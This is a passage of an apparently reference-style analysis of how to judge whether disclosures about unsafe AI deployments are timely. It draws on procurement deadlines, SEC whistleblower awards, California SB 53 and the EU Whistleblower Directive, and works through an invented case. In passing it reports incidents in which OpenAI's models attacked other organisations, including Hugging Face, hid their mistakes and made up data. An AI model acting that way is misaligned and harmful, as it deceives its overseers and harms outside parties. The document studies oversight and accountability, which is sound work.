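| Securities fraud lawsuit | The investor discovered or should have discovered the fraud | 2 years, with a five-year limit | The claim fails |
| Laches | The claimant could reasonably have acted | No fixed period | The court may refuse a remedy if the delay did harm |

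Short filing deadlines suit decisions that become harder to reverse every day. Once an agency awards a contract, the winner hires staff and buys equipment, and the public starts to depend on the service. An objection raised before bids are due may require the agency only to correct a sentence in the solicitation. GAO says its deadlines are meant to give bidders a fair chance to complain without unduly delaying the government's purchases.

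A dismissed employee's claim for lost pay disrupts much less, so the law can allow more time. The employee may need months to find a lawyer and another job, and the employer may hold most of the evidence. But over a long period witnesses forget and companies delete records, which is one reason for an outer limit even when the victim could not have discovered the wrong.

A very short deadline can also encourage weak complaints, since people who are unsure must act before they can check. The procurement rules reduce this problem by requiring agencies to tell losing bidders about the decision and, often, to explain it. Bidders also usually have a direct financial reason to read the documents carefully. A ten-day deadline would have made little sense for Merck's investors, because nobody had to tell them what the company privately believed about its drug.

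## Judging whether a disclosure about an AI deployment came in time

Someone who discloses an unsafe AI deployment faces no deadline like the ten-day limit on bid protests. A late disclosure is usually still protected, but it may earn a smaller reward, attract more suspicion and do less good.

### Deadlines in the AI laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets incident deadlines only for developers. It sets none for covered employees who report a danger or a violation, or for members of the public who report an incident. The time limits that Pingen lists for the European AI Office's whistleblower tool likewise bind only the Office.

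Article 6 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), does not include speed among its conditions for protection. People may have to wait three or six months before going public so that the company or the authority has time to act, but they do not lose protection under the directive by waiting longer.

National laws can be stricter. Under Slovenia's *Reporting Persons Protection Act* (2023), people lose protection if they report two or more years after the breach ended. For a false system card, the deadline would depend on whether the breach ended on release day or continued until the developer corrected the card. If the developer published the card in March 2027 and corrected it a year later, the two years would end in March 2029 on the first reading and in March 2030 on the second.

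Bulgaria once had a two-year limit on reports but removed it, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Whistleblower Protections Amended*. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) criticises one country, which it does not name, for not following up reports of breaches more than two years old. The Commission is right that this makes the directive less effective, especially for AI, where a hidden test result may come out only years later in a lawsuit.

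The US Congress has explicitly provided that a federal employee's disclosure does not lose protection because of how long ago the events it describes happened. Ganz and Koch want AI whistleblower laws to include the same rule.

A deadline for complaining about retaliation is different from a deadline for disclosing wrongdoing, though the two are easy to confuse. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* describes a worker at a rural water association who said her employer had fired her on 10 October 1992 for complaining about inaccurate records and waste. She wrote to a senator on 17 November, 38 days later. Her case failed because the letter, even if it counted as a retaliation complaint, missed the 30-day limit. That limit ran from the firing, regardless of when she had complained about the records.

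Delay can still affect protection indirectly. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that a developer's activities "pose" a danger or that the developer "has violated" the act. An employee who waits until the developer has deleted a dangerous model may therefore have only a past violation to report. Taking the model off the market may not end the danger, because the act also covers risks from storing a model. Under the directive, protection depends on what the person reasonably believed when reporting. Someone who has waited three months must take account of anything they have learned since, such as a repeat test showing that the first result was a mistake.

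### Rewards, credibility and blame

SB 53 offers no rewards, but an employee of an AI company that misled its investors might seek one from the SEC. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining amount of award*, a whistleblower whose maximum award is $5 million or less normally receives that maximum, which is 30 percent of the money collected. A whistleblower who delays unreasonably usually loses that advantage, so on $10 million collected, the award could fall from $3 million to as little as $1 million.

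The SEC counts a prompt internal report in a person's favour, but such a report does not excuse every later delay. The National Law Review describes a whistleblower who reported internally, then waited about a year and a half before going to the SEC and lost the presumption of a full award. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2020) reduced the award of someone who had known of a fraud for about two years while it continued to harm investors. The order contrasts this with an earlier case in which the SEC made no reduction for delay, partly because the person had "repeatedly and tenaciously objected" inside the organisation. A person's actions during a delay seem to matter at least as much as its length.

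How much a delay weakens a disclosure's credibility depends on the evidence. Someone's memory of a conversation becomes less convincing over the months, but a dated test log does not. People will also question the motive of a discloser who breaks a long silence just after losing a job or selling shares, though a genuine log still proves that the test took place.

Someone who discloses late can be protected and believed and still deserve blame for waiting. Suppose an engineer knows of conclusive evidence that a model is dangerous and says nothing for a year while people use it. She has let down anyone it harmed in that time. But staying silent for a second year would be worse, so her delay is not a reason against disclosing.

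### The case for speaking early

A company can change its plans most easily before it releases a model. IBTimes UK reported that the Axios sources described models the companies had not yet released, so by this standard their disclosure came in time.

Evidence is also easier to find early. Staff remember what happened, and engineers can often repeat a test on the same version of the model. Early evidence also helps the company if the accusation is wrong. SB 53's duty to keep redacted text does not cover a test result that was never in the document.

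In the SEC's *Whistleblower Award Proceeding* (2015), the former employee who received about $325,000 wanted a larger award, arguing that the SEC had given too little attention to the risks whistleblowers face and that pressure to report quickly leads to poor tips. The SEC replied that people can send a tip and add to it later, and that this person had not needed more time to understand what was happening. Most of the illegal profits recovered in the SEC's case were made after the employee learned of the misconduct and before they reported it.

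But an employee who wants to speak before a release may not yet have a breach of law to report. As LawAI explains, only covered employees have protection for reporting anything else, and a misleading system card does not exist until the company publishes it. Under the strict view, many employees would therefore have to speak during the weeks when the law protects them least. This is a good excuse for not going to an official before the release, but a weaker one for not asking a manager whether the card will mention the result, though asking can also be risky.

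The release date is also too late a deadline for disclosing some dangers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that catastrophic risks may emerge from a company's internal use of a model long before the public can use it.

### The case for allowing delay

Fear is a common reason for delaying disclosure. Transformer notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed employees could lose large future payouts. It also notes that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through the legal team that would also defend the company. An employee in that position may reasonably spend several weeks finding a lawyer.

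The SEC gave fear little weight in 2015 because Congress had by then created rewards and allowed anonymous reports, and the employee had reported anonymously through a lawyer. That reasoning does not apply well to California, where a report about AI to the Attorney General earns no reward under SB 53 and comes with no guarantee of anonymity. It applies better to the AI Office's tool, which accepts anonymous reports.

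Some problems also become clear only when someone connects several events. Frenkel and colleagues counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's models had, for example, attacked other organisations, hidden their mistakes or made up data. An engineer who saw only one of these might have taken it for an ordinary bug. The SEC made a similar allowance in 2015, treating an employee's delay in reporting as less serious because the employee had seen only one violation and did not know how large the fraud was.

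A danger to the public is still a danger even if someone should have reported it sooner. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, describe an engineer at Microsoft who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot Designer image generator was producing graphic and violent content. The product was already on sale, so he could not affect the decision to release it, but Microsoft could still have added the warnings and restrictions he wanted.

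A continuing danger is a reason to listen to a late disclosure, but it does not excuse the person who made it late, because the danger was also a reason to hurry. Fear better explains why someone would avoid journalists than why they would avoid a lawyer or an anonymous channel.

It helps to judge each disclosure separately, as in the case of the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poorly monitored tests. They sent their warning months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of the warning only about two months after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack. The public disclosure came too late to prevent the attack, but legislators and customers still learned from it the important fact that executives had been warned.

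### Speaking too soon

A person who worries too much about being late may speak before ruling out an innocent explanation, such as a grading error. The SEC's advice to report early and add details later works for a confidential report, because an official can wait for the details before acting. It works badly for a newspaper story, because many readers will never see a later correction. The weaker the evidence, the more important it is to take it first to someone who can check it privately.

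That may be impossible if the release is two days away. An evaluator could then give an official an early warning without misleading them by saying exactly how weak the evidence is, for example that the model gave dangerous instructions in one run out of three.

### Which timing rules suit AI

An insider who warns of a danger is usually protecting other people, unlike a losing bidder, which is trying to win a contract for itself. The insider also gets no notice that a test result is missing, whereas the agency normally tells a bidder that it has lost.

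The *Blue & Gold* rule is a poor model for judging whether a disclosure came in time. Under that rule, a bidder who stays silent about a visible flaw loses its own objection, which is fair enough. But if an employee's silence could invalidate a later warning about a dangerous model, the loss would fall on members of the public who never had a chance to object.

A closer parallel to the silent bidder would be a rival company that found a flaw in a model before its launch and withheld it until launch day, or an employee who kept quiet until after a share sale. It is reasonable to think less of both, but somebody should still check whether their claims are true.

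The rules about knowledge fit AI better. English courts start the time limit when a bidder has facts that clearly point to a breach, even if they don't prove it. GAO did not let Wright Brothers wait for information it did not need. By the same reasoning, an employee should not wait for a complete account of why the company left a result out.

An employee who notices a missing result may need time to find out whether anyone left it out on purpose, at least before accusing the company of dishonesty. *Merck v. Reynolds* suggests this, because the investors in that case also needed evidence of what Merck believed. SB 53 similarly excuses honest and reasonable mistakes.

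The legal doctrine of laches is probably the most useful model, because it depends on the reasons for a delay and the harm it did rather than on the number of days. A company has a fair complaint if it deleted the relevant logs in the ordinary course of business while its critic waited, but a much weaker one if the logs still exist and the delay only gave it more time to sell the model.

### When an outsider should have known

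Outsiders learn almost nothing from a model's release about how the company tested it, so it is rarely fair to measure their delay in disclosing from the release date alone.

The system card may reveal more. If the developer's framework promises a test for biological weapons and the card does not mention one, a careful reader can spot the gap on release day. The Midas Project made this kind of comparison when it accused OpenAI of breaking the law. A watchdog group that regularly reads these documents would have trouble explaining a silence of several months, but an ordinary customer would not, because few customers compare the two.

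If the card describes the test but leaves out one bad run, outsiders can't see that anything is missing. The time should then be counted from a later leak, but only if the leak identifies the model and the result. The Axios report did not identify the models, so it gave outsiders a reason to ask questions but no specific decision to challenge. A marked redaction has much the same effect, because readers know something is missing but not whether it is alarming.

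### An invented case

In this invented case, a large California developer gets an alarming result from a test of a new model on 2 March. It decides on 9 March to deploy the model and releases it on 16 March with a system card that omits the result. An employee who was not involved in the test learns of the omission on 20 March, reports it through the company's internal process on 23 March, and tells a journalist on 1 June.

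The table applies three periods from procurement law. It leaves out the first day, as GAO does, and ignores weekends. Counting the first day, as Britain's Procurement Act does, would make every deadline one day earlier.

| Counting from | 10 days end | 30 days end | Three months end | Days until 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, the test | 12 March | 1 April | 2 June | 91 |
| 9 March, the decision | 19 March | 8 April | 9 June | 84 |
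| 16 March, the release | 26 March | 15 April | 16 June | 77 |
| 20 March, the employee learns | 30 March | 19 April | 20 June | 73 |
| 23 March, the internal report | 2 April | 22 April | 23 June | 70 |

The fairest starting point is 20 March, when the employee learned of the omission. The internal report came three days later, in time under every rule. The press disclosure is 63 days late under the 10-day rule and 43 days late under the 30-day rule, but 19 days early under the three-month rule.

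The answer would differ for a colleague who had run the test. She would have known of the danger on 2 March and could have warned managers before they decided. But she could not have complained about the system card until 16 March, so each complaint needs its own starting date.

The company's reply to the internal report also matters, because GAO gives a bidder ten more days after an agency turns down its first complaint. Under SB 53's monthly updates, the employee should hear from the company by about 23 April and 23 May. If the company first refuses on 23 May to correct the card, the employee goes to the journalist nine days later, within even the ten-day period. If it refused on 23 April, the employee has waited 39 days.

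Under the EU directive, a disclosure on 1 June could be too early. The company's answer might not be due until 30 June, and the employee would also have had to report to an authority, unless one of the exceptions applied.

On these facts, the employee raised the issue promptly inside the company but was rather slow to take it outside. Waiting for the first monthly update was reasonable. If the company promised nothing in that update, the employee had good reason to go to the Attorney General in late April, and SB 53 makes the omission reportable if the company ran the test under its framework. Going to the journalist sooner would not have made that disclosure safer, because California law does not expressly protect it, whenever it is made.

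### Changing one fact

If the employee also learned on 20 March that someone was using the model to prepare an attack, all three periods would be far too long. An employee who followed SB 53's 24-hour limit for developers would call the police by 21 March. Even the internal report on 23 March would be too late. A disclosure on 1 June would be very hard to excuse, though still worth making if the danger remained.

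Now suppose there was no such attack, but a manager told the employee on 25 March that the alarming result was a grading error. On 25 May the employee finds a message showing that the manager knew the grading was correct. It would be fair to count from 25 May, provided the employee had been diligent. The press disclosure then came after seven days, within all three periods. But if anyone on the team could have checked the grading in an afternoon, the employee should probably have done so in March.

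Finally, suppose the discloser is an outside evaluator that ran the test. The evaluator knows the result on 2 March and can read the system card on 16 March, so it has less excuse than the employee for not noticing the omission at once. By 1 June, 77 days have passed since the release. If its contract gave the developer 30 days to review a draft, the evaluator would have to explain only the other 47. It may also know less than the employee about what the company did next, such as whether staff repeated the test or added a safeguard. SB 53 would not protect the evaluator from losing access to the developer's models, which is another reason to allow it some time for legal advice.

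### Factors for judging timeliness

These factors are this reference's synthesis. No court or regulator has adopted them as a test for AI disclosures.

1. **Knowledge.** Count from when the person had facts that clearly pointed to a danger or a false statement, or would have had them after reasonable checks. A suspicion is not enough, and certainty is not necessary.
2. **What could still change.** A person who knows before a release has more reason to hurry than one who learns afterwards. An imminent danger leaves hours or days.
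3. **Use of the time.** Checking the evidence, reporting internally and getting legal advice all count in the person's favour, but an unanswered internal report does not justify waiting indefinitely.
4. **Reason for the delay.** Concealment by the company is a very good excuse and a realistic fear of retaliation is a fairly good one. Waiting for a share sale is a bad one.
5. **Harm from the delay.** This includes harm to people who used the model or were exposed to its risks, as well as any evidence the company lost that it needed for its defence.
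6. **Recipient.** An official who can check a claim in private may hear it earlier, and on weaker evidence, than a newspaper's readers.
7. **Continuing importance.** If the model is still in use or the false statement still stands, the disclosure deserves attention however late it is.
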